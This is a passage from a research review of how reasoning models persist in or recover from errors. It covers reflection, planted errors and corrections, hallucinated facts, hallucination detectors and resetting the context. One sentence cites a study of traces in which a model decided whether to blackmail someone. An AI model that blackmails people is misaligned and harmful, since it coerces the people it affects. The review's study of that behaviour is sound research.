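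Training on the sixth set of Qwen3-8B traces instead of the first raised accuracy by an average of 4.05 percentage points. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points and reflection for 0.3, although the models wrote 5,636 more tokens of reflection per trace. With DeepSeek-R1 traces, better first answers accounted for 2.65 points and reflection for 1.15. Reflective training data therefore worked mostly like Method A in the earlier example, which made errors rarer without making recovery more likely. Kang and colleagues suggest that such traces expose a model to more ways of solving each problem, but did not test this.

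They did test whether examples of successful correction teach a model to correct itself. For about 6,000 problems, they had one trace in which a wrong answer became right and another in which every candidate was right. They built five training sets in which the share of corrective traces ranged from 0% to 100%, and then measured how often a wrong candidate was followed by a right one:

| Model | No corrective traces | Half corrective | All corrective |
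|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 5.0% | 5.8% | 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 4.1% | 4.5% | 3.6% |

The results show no trend. They are the study's most direct evidence about recovery because the denominator contains only wrong answers, although they cover only the next candidate after each one. They suggest that imitating corrections isn't enough to improve recovery, at least for small models and a few thousand examples. Corrective traces may also teach a model to write the wrong answer that comes before the correction.

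Kang and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. First answers improved by 7.7 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 points in the 32-billion-parameter one, while the contribution of reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

These are points of overall accuracy, however, and could hide a modest improvement in how often reflection corrects a wrong answer. Suppose reflection corrects 3 answers in every 100 both before and after training, while wrong first answers fall from 40 to 32. The share of wrong first answers that it corrects then rises from 7.5% to 9.4%, although reflection contributes the same number of points.

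### Repeating the same flaw

In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied flaw repetition (the looping mentioned earlier) on two factual question sets, SimpleQA and TriviaQA. In one example, when asked for a line from a television series, DeepMath-Zero repeated the same false quotation in slightly different words and never gave a valid answer.

Yao and colleagues grouped reasoning models by training method and compared them with their non-reasoning counterparts. They also took one model from each group and had another language model check its wrong answers for repeated flaws.

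| Training | Models | Change in SimpleQA accuracy (points) | Change in TriviaQA accuracy (points) | Wrong answers with flaw repetition (SimpleQA, TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 | +2.2 to +4.0 | 5.6%, 5.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 | −29.9 to −5.6 | 17.8%, 14.7% |
| Fine-tuning only | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 | −16.0 to +1.7 | 9.7%, 17.9% |

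The group with both stages of training did best on every measure. But the groups also differ in their base models, training data and developers, and each figure in the last column comes from a single model. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they compared released models without running the training themselves. Yu and colleagues reviewed 58 sources and found no matched comparison in which a specified intervention improved reasoning while making a model less reliable on facts.

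Flaw repetition is also a poor measure of persistence. Yao and colleagues looked for it only in wrong answers, so their figures don't measure how often a model repeats a false statement and then recovers. In some of these failures, the model loops and never gives an answer, rather than relying on an earlier error in a later step.

Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, tested whether models repeat a mistake after someone points it out. They asked eight models to supply questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test without copying existing items. The test consists of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The models included o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek's reasoning model,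 as well as ordinary models such as GPT-4.1.

Three language models judged the questions. When a question failed, the model that wrote it had to explain the failure, write itself advice and try again. The average share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. Among the attempts that failed again, 85.4% failed in the same category as before. A few categories accounted for most failures, so random draws from the same mix would have matched 74.7% of the time, and only the excess of about 11 points suggests persistence.

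Reflection did not clearly cause the improvement either. Asking only for a replacement worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written advice, and reasoning models gained no more than other models. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) similarly found that reflection did no better than fresh attempts in small code models.

A model can fail in the same category twice without repeating the same error, for example by copying two different puzzles. In one case, though, o4-mini seems to have carried an error over. It chose a well-known puzzle about lily pads, reasoned wrongly that it wasn't part of the test, and chose it again for the same reason on its second attempt. Still, each second attempt was a new request made after the judges had flagged the failure, so the study doesn't show how often models notice and repair errors within a single trace.

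### False facts and wrong answers

Factual questions allow a more direct test of whether false statements in a trace are associated with wrong answers. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini-2.5-Flash 2,000 mostly simple questions, such as who wrote a given book, and sampled 100 traces for each. Half of the questions came from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA, and half from EntityQuestions.

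Language models extracted the factual statements from each trace and removed any that restated the question or revealed the answer. Gemini-2.5-Flash then checked each remaining statement with web search. Gekhman and colleagues called a trace clean if all its statements were correct and hallucinated if at least one was false. They dropped traces that contained no factual statements or whose statements the search could not confirm or refute.

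On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of traces without hallucinations ended in a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of traces with them. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. These gaps don't establish that hallucinations cause wrong answers, because an obscure question can lead to both.

Gekhman and colleagues compared clean and hallucinated traces for the same question. They kept questions with at least ten traces of each kind and dropped those that the model always or never got right. They then plotted each question's accuracy in clean traces on the horizontal axis and its accuracy in hallucinated traces on the vertical axis. If false facts made no difference, the points should scatter around a line with a slope of 1. The fitted slopes were 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions.

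If such a line passed through the origin with a slope of 0.84, a question answered correctly in 50% of clean traces would be answered correctly in 42% of hallucinated ones. This 8-point gap is much smaller than the pooled gap on EntityQuestions, so most of the pooled gap probably reflects differences in question difficulty.

The comparison controls for everything fixed about a question, including its difficulty, its wording and how often the subject appears in the training data. It can't control for differences between samples. In one sample, for example, the model might confuse the author with someone of the same name, and that confusion would cause both its false claims and its wrong answer about the book.

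The slopes may also exaggerate the effect. Some accuracies are estimated from only ten traces, and random error in the horizontal values flattens a fitted line, so the slope would be somewhat below 1 even if false facts did not reduce accuracy. The difference between each question's two accuracies, averaged across questions, would be a more reliable measure.

The fact-checker also had instructions to call a fact incorrect if it found no evidence, so it could have labeled obscure true facts as hallucinations. Gekhman and colleagues verified 20 of its labels by hand and found no mistakes, but a checker with a 10% error rate would get 20 labels right about one time in eight.

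They also simulated a simple remedy, which is to prefer traces whose facts check out:

| Traces used | SimpleQA-Verified accuracy | EntityQuestions accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Only those that state facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Only those whose facts are all correct | 31.3% | 59.8% |

At least half of each gain came from choosing traces that stated any facts at all. Requiring the facts to be correct added 1.1 and 1.4 points. Even this smaller gain would not mean that hallucinations persist less, because the method discards traces with errors instead of helping the model recover from them. The method would also need several samples per question and a search for every fact.

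Another result from Gekhman and colleagues suggests why false facts don't do more damage. When they replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy was still higher than with reasoning off (26.2% vs. 20.6% on SimpleQA-Verified and 55.4% vs. 45.7% on EntityQuestions). Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from the extra computation, whatever the trace contains. But the content also matters, because a list of the facts from the original traces helped more than filler of similar length.

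In some fields, false claims barely affect the answer. *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026) looked at claims about functional groups, the clusters of atoms that largely determine how a molecule reacts. Invented claims were unrelated to whether the answer was right, and corrupting the claims hardly changed the probability of the right answer. But swapping the entire trace changed about 30% of the answers that had been correct.

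A false statement in an unaltered trace can thus cause the wrong answer, result from the same confusion as the answer, or be irrelevant to it. To tell which, researchers have to intervene, as Chen and colleagues did by resampling from natural errors and Lu and colleagues did by editing traces about internet standards.

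## Experiments that plant or correct an error mid-reasoning

Two experiments that edited reasoning traces seem to give conflicting evidence on whether errors persist. When Von Recum and colleagues planted errors in correct traces, the models still reached the right answer nearly every time. Lu and colleagues inserted true statements as corrections in traces that contained hallucinations, but most of the answers stayed wrong.

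### Errors planted in correct traces

Von Recum and colleagues tested nine open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Besides the 600 mathematics problems described earlier, they used 231 science and 326 logic problems, again keeping only those that every model had solved. Six of their seven alterations changed a single step, and the seventh, paraphrasing, rewrote everything up to the cut. The experiment produced about 2.9 million continuations.

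| Alteration | Median change in trace length | Gain from adding "Wait" (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A correct step by another model | +6% | 0.6 |
| A paraphrase of the trace so far | −37% | 3.0 |
| A paragraph from Wikipedia | +158% | 3.2 |
| Random characters | +18% | 2.2 |
| A wrong step | +16% | 0.9 |
| A false mathematical fact | +20% | 1.1 |
| The opening of an unrelated chain of thought | +35% | 20.5 |

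The middle column gives the median of the nine models' averages. The last column comes from a separate test on logic problems, discussed below.

On the majority standard, which requires five right answers out of eight, most models scored close to 100% after most alterations. Larger models recovered more often. Later insertions did less damage, as expected when most of the correct work is already in the prefix.

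One problem was to find a two-digit number that meets a condition when a 5 is put in front of it. The planted false claim was that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the number with the 5 in front. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 continued with "Wait, no, that's not quite right", went back to the wording of the problem, which contained everything it needed to reject the claim, and wrote the correct equation.

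Planting more errors barely lowered the accuracy of the strongest models. Von Recum and colleagues inserted up to five wrong steps into traces on logic problems, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. Accuracy for QwQ-32B fell only from 99.8% after one wrong step to 99.1% after five, but it fell from 94.2% to 84.9% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 63.4% to 45.6% for the smallest model.

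The researchers also had one model finish another's altered trace. QwQ-32B met the majority standard on 97.1% of traces that the smallest model had started. The smallest model met it on 67.1% of traces that QwQ-32B had started, barely more than the 65.3% it reached on its own. Recovery depended much more on the model that continued the trace than on the one that started it.

Recovery took extra computation. A Wikipedia paragraph made traces more than 200% longer on average across the nine models, wherever it appeared. Much of that average comes from the smallest model and Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Phi-4-reasoning-plus's traces also grew by 404% after a correct step, so dealing with errors does not explain its extra length. A false fact made a typical model's trace about a fifth longer.

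### What expressions of doubt contribute

After an alteration, models often wrote something like "Wait, hold on". Von Recum and colleagues had a language model label whether each of the next 20 sentences expressed doubt, and its labels agreed closely with those of human annotators. In unaltered traces, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt. The share jumped after noise or an error, then returned to normal within about five sentences. Doubt was slightly more common in traces that later reached the right answer.

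Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. It removed hedges and second thoughts, so only 6.8% of sentences in the paraphrased text expressed doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in 7.6% of their sentences. Although the paraphrases were meant to preserve the content, they reduced accuracy more consistently than any other alteration, including the planted errors. Seven of the nine models also wrote shorter traces. Von Recum and colleagues concluded that the models had lost a cue for checking their work and stopped too soon.

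That explanation is plausible, but paraphrasing changed more than the tone. It replaced the whole prefix, whereas the other alterations affected one step. GPT-5.1 compared 100 paraphrases per subject with the originals and judged 7% in mathematics and 8% in logic not to be equivalent, so some of the lost accuracy may reflect lost content. The other two models wrote traces more than three times as long after a paraphrase, which doesn't fit the idea that they stopped too soon.

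A more direct test added the word "Wait" after each alteration. On logic problems cut at 10% of their length, this raised majority scores by about one point after a wrong step or a false fact, where most models had little room to improve, and by 20.5 points after the opening of an unrelated chain of thought. The average in the unrelated case must therefore have started at 79.5% or lower, in contrast to the near-perfect recovery elsewhere. "Wait" seems to have helped mainly when the model had drifted away from the question.

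Expressions of doubt are also a poor sign of whether a trace is wrong. In *Confidence-Guided Self-Refinement*, Jin, Tanno and colleagues (2026) considered using words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" to decide when a model should try again, but dropped the idea because correct traces often contained these words too.

### Corrections inserted into hallucinated traces

Lu and colleagues wanted questions whose answers they could check against a closed set of documents. They chose Requests for Comments (RFCs), the numbered documents that define internet standards. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the questions and five answers to each, and human reviewers working with models checked the answers. The resulting 1,515 questions fall into four groups:

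- 439 simple questions about an RFC, such as which document it replaced, that the model consistently answered wrongly.
- 500 "why" questions with true premises that it consistently answered correctly.
- 484 "why" questions containing three false facts, where at least four of the five answers failed to correct them all.
- 92 questions of the same kind where all five answers corrected all three facts.

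The last two groups came from a pool of 863 questions with false premises, so the model fully rejected the premises in only 10.7% of cases. Lu and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards agreeing with the prompt. But their standard required 15 successful corrections per question. If each correction were independent, a model that succeeded 86% of the time would meet this standard on only about 10% of questions. Even in the 484 failures, the model adopted only 26% of the false facts, corrected 29%, and rejected 45% without offering a replacement.

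The hallucinated traces contained more reflection, averaging 9.33 reflections per trace for the simple questions and 7.12 for the questions with false premises, compared with 4.40 for the correctly answered questions. Lu and colleagues conclude that reflection amplifies hallucinations. Part of the difference comes from length, because the hallucinated traces also contained more claims. There were about 18 reflections per 100 claims in both hallucinated groups and about 12 in the correctly answered group.

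The correctly answered questions were also of a different kind from the simple ones and, unlike those with false premises, contained no errors to puzzle over. The 92 successful rejections would have been a better comparison for the 484 failures, but Lu and colleagues give no reflection counts for them. The traces of the rejections were slightly longer than those of the failures, at 1,254 tokens against 1,173. Models may just reflect more when a question is hard.

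In one trace, reflection did little to help because the model lacked the relevant knowledge. Asked which document RFC 3866 had replaced, the model recalled RFC 3866's title as one about email headers, but RFC 3866 is about language tags in directory services. It wrote "Wait, let me check" and then made up a search result that confirmed the false title. After going through several other email standards, it wrongly concluded that RFC 3866 had replaced nothing. Unlike the model with the two-digit number, it could not find its mistake by rereading the question.

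In the editing experiment, Lu and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 find the first false statement in each of 40 hallucinated traces and write a correction in the style of the trace. They inserted the correction before, at or after the false statement and discarded the rest of the trace. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 then continued from there. Early corrections influenced the subsequent reasoning more than late ones did.

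The model accepted 71.83% of the corrections, but the hallucination disappeared in only 22.5% of cases. In one example, the model accepted the correction and dropped a false claim, then reached a wrong answer through a different false claim.

The two rates come from different aggregates. A rate of 22.5% could be 9 of the 40 traces or 27 of the 120 edited versions, but no whole number out of 40 or 120 gives 71.83%. One rate therefore can't be divided by the other, and it is unclear how many of the accepted corrections led to a right answer.

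Using a much smaller model to finish DeepSeek-R1's original traces may also have lowered the success rate. Recovery in the other experiment depended mostly on the finishing model, so a larger one might have reversed more of the hallucinations. It would probably also have known more about RFCs.

### Detecting the hallucinations

A program that reliably flagged hallucinations could signal when the model should correct itself. Lu and colleagues used their data to test seven detectors that don't look anything up. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated case a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, so random guessing would score 50%.

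| Detector | What it measures | Accuracy | AUROC | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit entropy | Spread of the next-token probabilities | 53.2% | 53.1% | Minutes |
| Attention strength | How much each token attends to itself | 54.1% | 45.9% | Minutes |
| Spectral entropy | Structure of the model's activations | 61.6% | 50.1% | Minutes |
| HDM2 | Score from a trained hallucination classifier | 36.7% | 45.5% | Minutes |
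| Claim-conditioned perplexity | Probability of a claim against alternatives that contradict it | 43.2% | 41.2% | Hours |
| SelfCheckGPT | Agreement among repeated answers | 54.7% | 71.4% | Hours |
| Semantic entropy | Agreement in meaning when asked about each claim | 79.0% | 85.2% | Days |

Only the last two methods ranked cases clearly better than chance. The test disadvantaged methods that look for disagreement, because the researchers had kept simple questions only if the model's wrong answers were consistent. Semantic entropy still did best, perhaps because it uses new questions about each claim instead of only regenerating the answer. But it could take two hours to process a text of about 1,000 tokens, which is far too slow to guide a model while it writes.

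Detecting a hallucinated response is also easier than finding the false statement in it. When Lu and colleagues examined individual claims in four sample cases, the three slower methods often made the same mistake as one another, either accepting a false claim or flagging a true one. A method that cuts a trace back to where the hallucination begins needs more precision than these methods showed.

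Later work found a stronger signal inside the model. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to predict whether a trace was correct. Its AUROC was 0.79 after the first reasoning step and reached 0.95, while a classifier that read only the text scored 0.59. On DeepSeek-R1, a model trained with reinforcement learning, the probe reached 0.85. A high score after a single step might mean that the probe detects hard problems rather than particular errors. Yuan and colleagues could not use the signal to repair the errors it predicted.

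### Why the results differ

The two experiments differ most obviously in their choice of problems. All nine models had solved every problem in the first experiment, while DeepSeek-R1 had failed about three fifths of the questions in the second. An error planted in an easy problem might do little harm because the model can solve the problem without the altered step.

Jia and Mu found that altering one step led Gemma-2-9B-IT, an ordinary instruction-following model, to a wrong answer more often on benchmarks where its normal accuracy was lower. This happened in 3.9% of continuations on school mathematics (normal accuracy 86.5%), 22.3% on the multiple-choice knowledge test MMLU (74.8%) and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard (57.9%).

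The type of error mattered much less than the difficulty of the task. Each of five kinds of false text did 12 to 24 percentage points more damage on BIG-Bench Hard than on MMLU. Altered numbers led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics and 64.5% on a harder arithmetic task. A reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 made fewer such errors overall, and difficulty affected it less.

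These results are good evidence that the first experiment made recovery look easier than it usually is because its problems were solvable. They may exaggerate the effect somewhat, since Jia and Mu kept a problem if the model had solved it once. The model probably solved some of the hardest tasks by luck, so a fresh continuation might have failed even without a planted error.

The number of errors also differed. Von Recum and colleagues typically added one error to an otherwise correct trace. The hallucinated traces of Lu and colleagues contained about seven false claims on average, and the researchers corrected only the first. Their edit discarded everything after the corrected claim, but the model could easily repeat the other false claims if it still treated them as true. Since any factual error in the new answer counted as persistence, a model could use the correction properly and still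 fail because it got another fact wrong.

Longer stretches of bad reasoning are harder to recover from, even for the same models. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed unhelpful text at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. The text was empty rambling, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question, or a complete but wrong attempt at the right question. They used problems in mathematics, science and programming, and several of their models also appear in the study by von Recum and colleagues.

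Accuracy fell under all four conditions, by as much as 92% of its original value. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after a complete wrong attempt, or after a complete attempt at the altered question, raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points, but to no more than about half of what the model achieved from scratch. Instructing the model to look for mistakes made almost no difference. In the first experiment, by contrast, the model usually had some of its own correct reasoning before the error and had not yet seen a wrong conclusion.

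Models sometimes failed to recover from unrelated reasoning even when they could recognize it as unrelated. When Yang and colleagues showed models the unrelated reasoning separately and asked whether it addressed the question, the larger ones were almost always right. But when the researchers put a short piece of the same reasoning at the start of each model's own trace, the largest model did worse than the smallest. The researchers read 30 failures by the 70-billion-parameter model. In 29 of them, the model reconsidered at least once, but only to check a step within the wrong problem.

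A third explanation is that a model can rederive a step in mathematics or logic but not a fact it never learned. The RFC 3866 trace fits this well, as does Jia and Mu's breakdown by subject, in which a planted error led to a wrong answer in 7.5% of cases for high-school psychology and 53.7% for "global facts". Lu and colleagues also found that corrections were less successful on the simple factual questions than on those with false premises. But none of these comparisons separates missing knowledge from general difficulty. A clean test would plant the same kind of false fact in questions of equal difficulty, only some of which contained the information needed to reject it.

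A model may not rederive a step even when it can. In *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) placed false equations in the prompts for 400 mathematics questions. They tested eight instruction-following models and scored each only on questions it could answer without the equations. Accuracy fell from 98.0% to 85.6% for GPT-4o-mini and from 76.9% to 26.4% for Mixtral-8×7B.

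In this test, the prompt had presented the equations as a possible way to solve the problem, so the models had some reason to follow them. But telling the models that the user might be wrong, and giving an example of how to correct the equations, helped only a little. GPT-4o-mini rose to 88.2%, while Mixtral-8×7B fell further, to 21.4%. Across the models, 48.25% of responses corrected the equations properly, 34.75% made a wrong or incomplete correction, and 17% made none.

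The false premises about RFCs could have had a similar effect. One question asked why certain network nodes must validate a checksum to prevent forgery of a cryptographic code. The model wrote that nobody could forge the code without a secret key, which undermined the premise, but then invented a scenario in which the premise held. Tsui found that models recover more often from an error in the user's message than from one in their own reply, but the wording of a message may matter as much as who wrote it. A "why" question assumes its premise is true and asks for an explanation, so it is less likely to prompt a correction than a calculation the model is asked to check.

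Corrections also helped more at the start of the answer than later in the reasoning. When Feng and colleagues made an 11-billion-parameter Llama model start its answer with the right equations, accuracy rose from 38% to 77%, still short of the original 88%. For the smallest model, a correction inserted after the first tenth of the steps could leave accuracy lower than no correction.

They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 1,054 examples that began with such a correction. Its accuracy rose from 85.6% to 95.1% on prompts with false equations, but fell from 98.0% to 95.3% on prompts without them. When the researchers also told the tuned model to correct errors, it gave the right answer in 95% of responses and the right correction in 80%, so at least one response in seven reached the right answer after a wrong correction.

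### From planted errors to natural ones

A model may recover from most planted errors but very few of its own, because researchers can plant an error at any step, while a model's own errors tend to occur at steps it finds hard. Suppose a model can reliably work out 95 of every 100 steps and gets the other five wrong. If researchers plant errors at random among the 100 steps, the model will be able to fix 95% of them. Its own errors will all be in the five steps it can't work out.

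Lu and colleagues provide a rough comparison within the same traces. In the 484 questions that contained false premises and led to failures, the model adopted 26% of the false facts it was given but 56% of the false claims it generated itself. GPT-4o-mini labelled the claims under human supervision, and including only failures affects both figures. Still, the difference is consistent with models' own errors being harder for them to reject.

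Planted text may also influence a model less because it reads like someone else's. *Thought Branches* (2025) compared ways of changing a sentence in traces where a model decided whether to blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Sentences written by hand or by another model had little effect, and the model often ignored or quickly overrode them. Replacements that the model generated itself at the same point had much larger effects. These were decisions rather than factual claims, but if the same holds for facts, experiments with planted errors understate how persistent a model's own errors are, and experiments with planted corrections understate how well it responds to its own corrections. The same bias could therefore have contributed to both of the results that seemed to conflict.

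Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, studied natural errors in mathematics, using problems that each model solved between 15% and 85% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 located the first wrong step in each trace:

| Model | Traces with an error | Reached the right answer | Persistence rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 489 | 34 | 93% |
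| Llama-3.1-8B | 701 | 120 | 83% |
| Mistral-7B | 761 | 72 | 91% |
| Phi-4 | 66 | 5 | 92% |

Almost all of these errors persisted, even though the model could sometimes solve the problem and mathematical steps can be rederived. These were ordinary instruction-following models, so the rates may not hold for reasoning models, which write far more reflection. Still, the comparison shows that a solvable problem and checkable steps don't guarantee recovery.

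The models in this study also had to state their confidence after every step. Their average stated confidence at the first error was at least 95%. When Theron replaced that figure with 10%, the models corrected 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points more of the errors than when it was 95%. The same change after a correct step lowered the share of problems solved by up to 22.8 points. The models' own ratings gave almost no indication of where the errors were, so the gain depended on Theron knowing which ratings to lower.

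Recovery rates for planted errors also include cases where the model bypassed the error instead of repairing it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes the two by hiding the question, so that the model has only the corrupted trace to work from.

A model's failure to recover from a planted error is more informative than a success. If it can't recover from an obvious error on a problem it normally solves, it will probably do no better with a subtle one on a harder problem, but recovering from the obvious error doesn't show that it would recover from the subtle one. Planting an error is close to the real situation when false statements come from outside the model, such as from a bad search result or another model's faulty output, provided that the planted error appears in the same place and with the same apparent authority.

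## Removing failed reasoning from the model's context

When a model identifies an error in its own reasoning, the error remains in its context and can still influence the next step. A reset removes the text that contains the error before the model continues. This keeps that text from influencing later steps, but it may also remove correct work.

Resets differ in how much of the earlier reasoning they leave in the context. The table shows four resets applied to the remainder problem, after the model has given the first residue as 29 and calculated two of the three products.

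| Reset | What the model still sees | What happens in the remainder problem |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh start | Only the question | The error goes, but so do three correct residues |
| Filtered context | The question and the steps that pass a filter | The three correct residues stay, if the filter rejects 29 and both products |
| Summary | The question and a short account of progress | "The product so far leaves 15" keeps the effect of the error and drops the line that would expose it |
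| Sliding window | The question and the most recent steps | The line with 29 drops out, but the latest product, 15, still depends on it |

Restarting the reasoning from the beginning is the only sure way to remove both an error and its consequences. The same model may still repeat the error, and restarting does not supply facts the model lacks. Cutting the trace back to just before the error would keep the earlier reasoning, but this requires finding the error first.

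### What a wrong draft costs

The benefit of starting over depends on how much harm a failed attempt does if it stays in the context. Cheng and colleagues measured this harm for 11 reasoning models on eight tasks: four sets of competition mathematics problems, graduate-level science (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU-Redux), code reasoning (CRUXEval-I) and the Game of 24. They tested the three proprietary models only on mathematics because of the cost.

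For each task, the three best open-weight models wrote the drafts. The test set included only problems that those models sometimes solved and sometimes failed, which left 13 of the 30 in AIME 2025. Each tested model received a problem with one or two wrong drafts and instructions to check each draft step by step, stop at the first fatal error, give a verdict, and then write a correct solution, reusing any sound ideas. The drafts contained only the written solutions, without the chains of thought behind them. A real failed trace would be much longer, so the results may not carry over exactly.

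On AIME 2025, one wrong draft cut GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 51.9% to 18.8% and GPT-5's from 87.5% to 81.7%. Most open-weight models lost roughly 10 to 20 percentage points on the mathematics sets. A second wrong draft often lowered accuracy further. Qwen3-8B, for example, fell from 45.7% to 20.2% with one draft and to 11.1% with two.

The strongest models' scores dropped much less. With one wrong draft, Gemini 3 Pro lost at most 4 points on any of the four sets and nothing on two of them. GPT-5's drop on AIME 2025 amounts to 12 of its 208 attempts, so a single problem could account for it. On one of the other sets, GPT-5 did slightly better with the wrong draft than without it.

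For the weaker models, extra attempts did not make up for leaving a wrong draft in the context. GPT-OSS-20B solved 40.0% of the AIME 2024 problems at least once in five tries with a wrong draft in its context, compared with 51.9% in a single attempt without the draft.

All the drafts shown to GPT-OSS-20B in these tests came from other models. Cheng and colleagues also had it revise its own answers, right or wrong, over several rounds. Its accuracy gradually declined, while that of a majority vote over independent attempts improved steadily.

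In the Game of 24, models that saw a wrong draft wrote solutions closer to it, by tree edit distance, than the solutions they wrote without a draft. The same was true with two drafts and when the researchers removed the sentence that allowed the model to reuse sound ideas.

### Knowing that the draft is wrong

If models only failed to notice the errors, a warning should solve the problem. To test this, Cheng and colleagues changed the prompt to say repeatedly that the draft was incorrect and that the model must not copy its answer. In another version, they left out both the warning and the instruction to check the draft. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2025 with one wrong draft.

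| Model | No draft | Model checks the draft | Prompt calls the draft wrong | No instruction to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% | 34.1% | 58.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | 17.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-32B | 78.4% | 61.5% | 71.4% | 62.5% |
| Nemotron-7B | 67.8% | 52.4% | 56.2% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% | 46.9% | 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.7% | 20.2% | 30.8% | 19.2% |

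The warning helped the Nemotron and Qwen3 models, but all four were still less accurate than when they started fresh. It did not help GPT-OSS-20B, and it lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy by another 21 points. In the Game of 24, solutions written after the warning still resembled the draft.

MMLU-Redux was an exception. Most of the models did better with a draft identified as wrong than with no draft, and Nemotron-32B's score rose from 67.2% to 80.3%. Its questions are multiple-choice, so part of the gain may come from ruling out one option.

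Cheng and colleagues also looked separately at attempts in which the model had called the draft incorrect. In these attempts, Nemotron-7B solved 83.1% of the AIME 2025 problems, compared with 67.8% from scratch. A model that can find the error in a draft is probably more likely to solve the problem anyway, so this result doesn't show that wrong drafts help. Despite this advantage, GPT-OSS-20B did worse after rejecting a draft than from scratch, solving 16.4% rather than 40.2% of the 2024 problems from HMMT, another mathematics competition.

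For GPT-OSS-20B, however, most of the loss in accuracy came from the instruction to check the draft. Without that instruction, its accuracy on AIME 2025 recovered to 46.6%, so the wrong draft alone accounts for only about 5 of the 33 points it lost. Checking makes responses longer, which Cheng and colleagues suggest may itself reduce accuracy. Removing the instruction changed the accuracy of each of the other five models by less than 6 points, so most of their loss came from the draft. GPT-OSS-20B, which had the largest drop, is therefore the least typical of the six models, and removing the instruction would have given it most of the benefit of a reset.

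### Rewriting or filtering the draft

Instead of deleting a draft, a model can try to clean it up. Cheng and colleagues compared two ways of doing this. In the first, the model rewrote the draft to fix its mistakes and then solved the problem with the new version in view. In the second, the model wrote a plan from the question alone, kept only the steps of the draft that seemed correct and fitted the plan, and then solved the problem with those steps in view. Neither method asked for a check in the last stage, so the fair comparison is with an untouched wrong draft and no instruction to check it. These are the results on AIME 2025:

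| Model | No draft | Untouched wrong draft | Rewritten draft | Filtered draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 58.2% | 68.3% | 65.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 46.6% | 48.6% | 47.6% |
| Nemotron-32B | 78.4% | 62.5% | 73.6% | 84.1% |
| Nemotron-7B | 67.8% | 46.6% | 63.9% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 34.1% | 38.0% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.7% | 19.2% | 39.4% | 52.9% |

Filtering worked better for most models, and the gap was wider on other tasks. On GPQA, the six models averaged 54.8% with no draft, 54.4% with a filtered draft, 36.0% with a rewritten one and 28.9% with an unedited one. Cheng and colleagues think the wrong draft also influences the model during rewriting, so the new version keeps its deeper mistakes. The plan used for filtering is safer because the model writes it before seeing the draft.

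Filtering didn't always restore accuracy. On MMLU-Redux, Qwen3-32B scored 39.1% with a filtered draft and 70.6% without a draft. The filtered text explained how each step fitted the plan, so where filtering did better than starting without a draft, the plan may have helped more than the surviving steps. Giving the model only the plan would test this.

Both methods also use more compute. Rewriting takes two passes through the model and filtering takes three, and each additional draft requires the extra work again. Cheng and colleagues compared these results only with single fresh attempts, not with a majority vote that used as much compute.

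### Training a model to start afresh

Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B to abandon a draft after judging it wrong. They built 80,000 examples from 40,000 mathematics problems, half with correct drafts and half with wrong ones. Each example with a wrong draft joined two pieces of the model's own reasoning, one in which it found the draft incorrect and one in which it solved the problem without having seen the draft. In the examples with correct drafts, the model confirmed the draft and reused its answer.

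| Problem set | No draft | Wrong draft, before and after fine-tuning | Correct draft, before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 51.9% | 17.5%, 40.6% | 73.1%, 50.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.9% | 18.8%, 20.7% | 73.6%, 49.0% |
| HMMT 2024 | 40.2% | 13.3%, 19.2% | 70.3%, 44.9% |
| HMMT 2025 | 58.6% | 21.2%, 27.8% | 76.8%, 49.1% |

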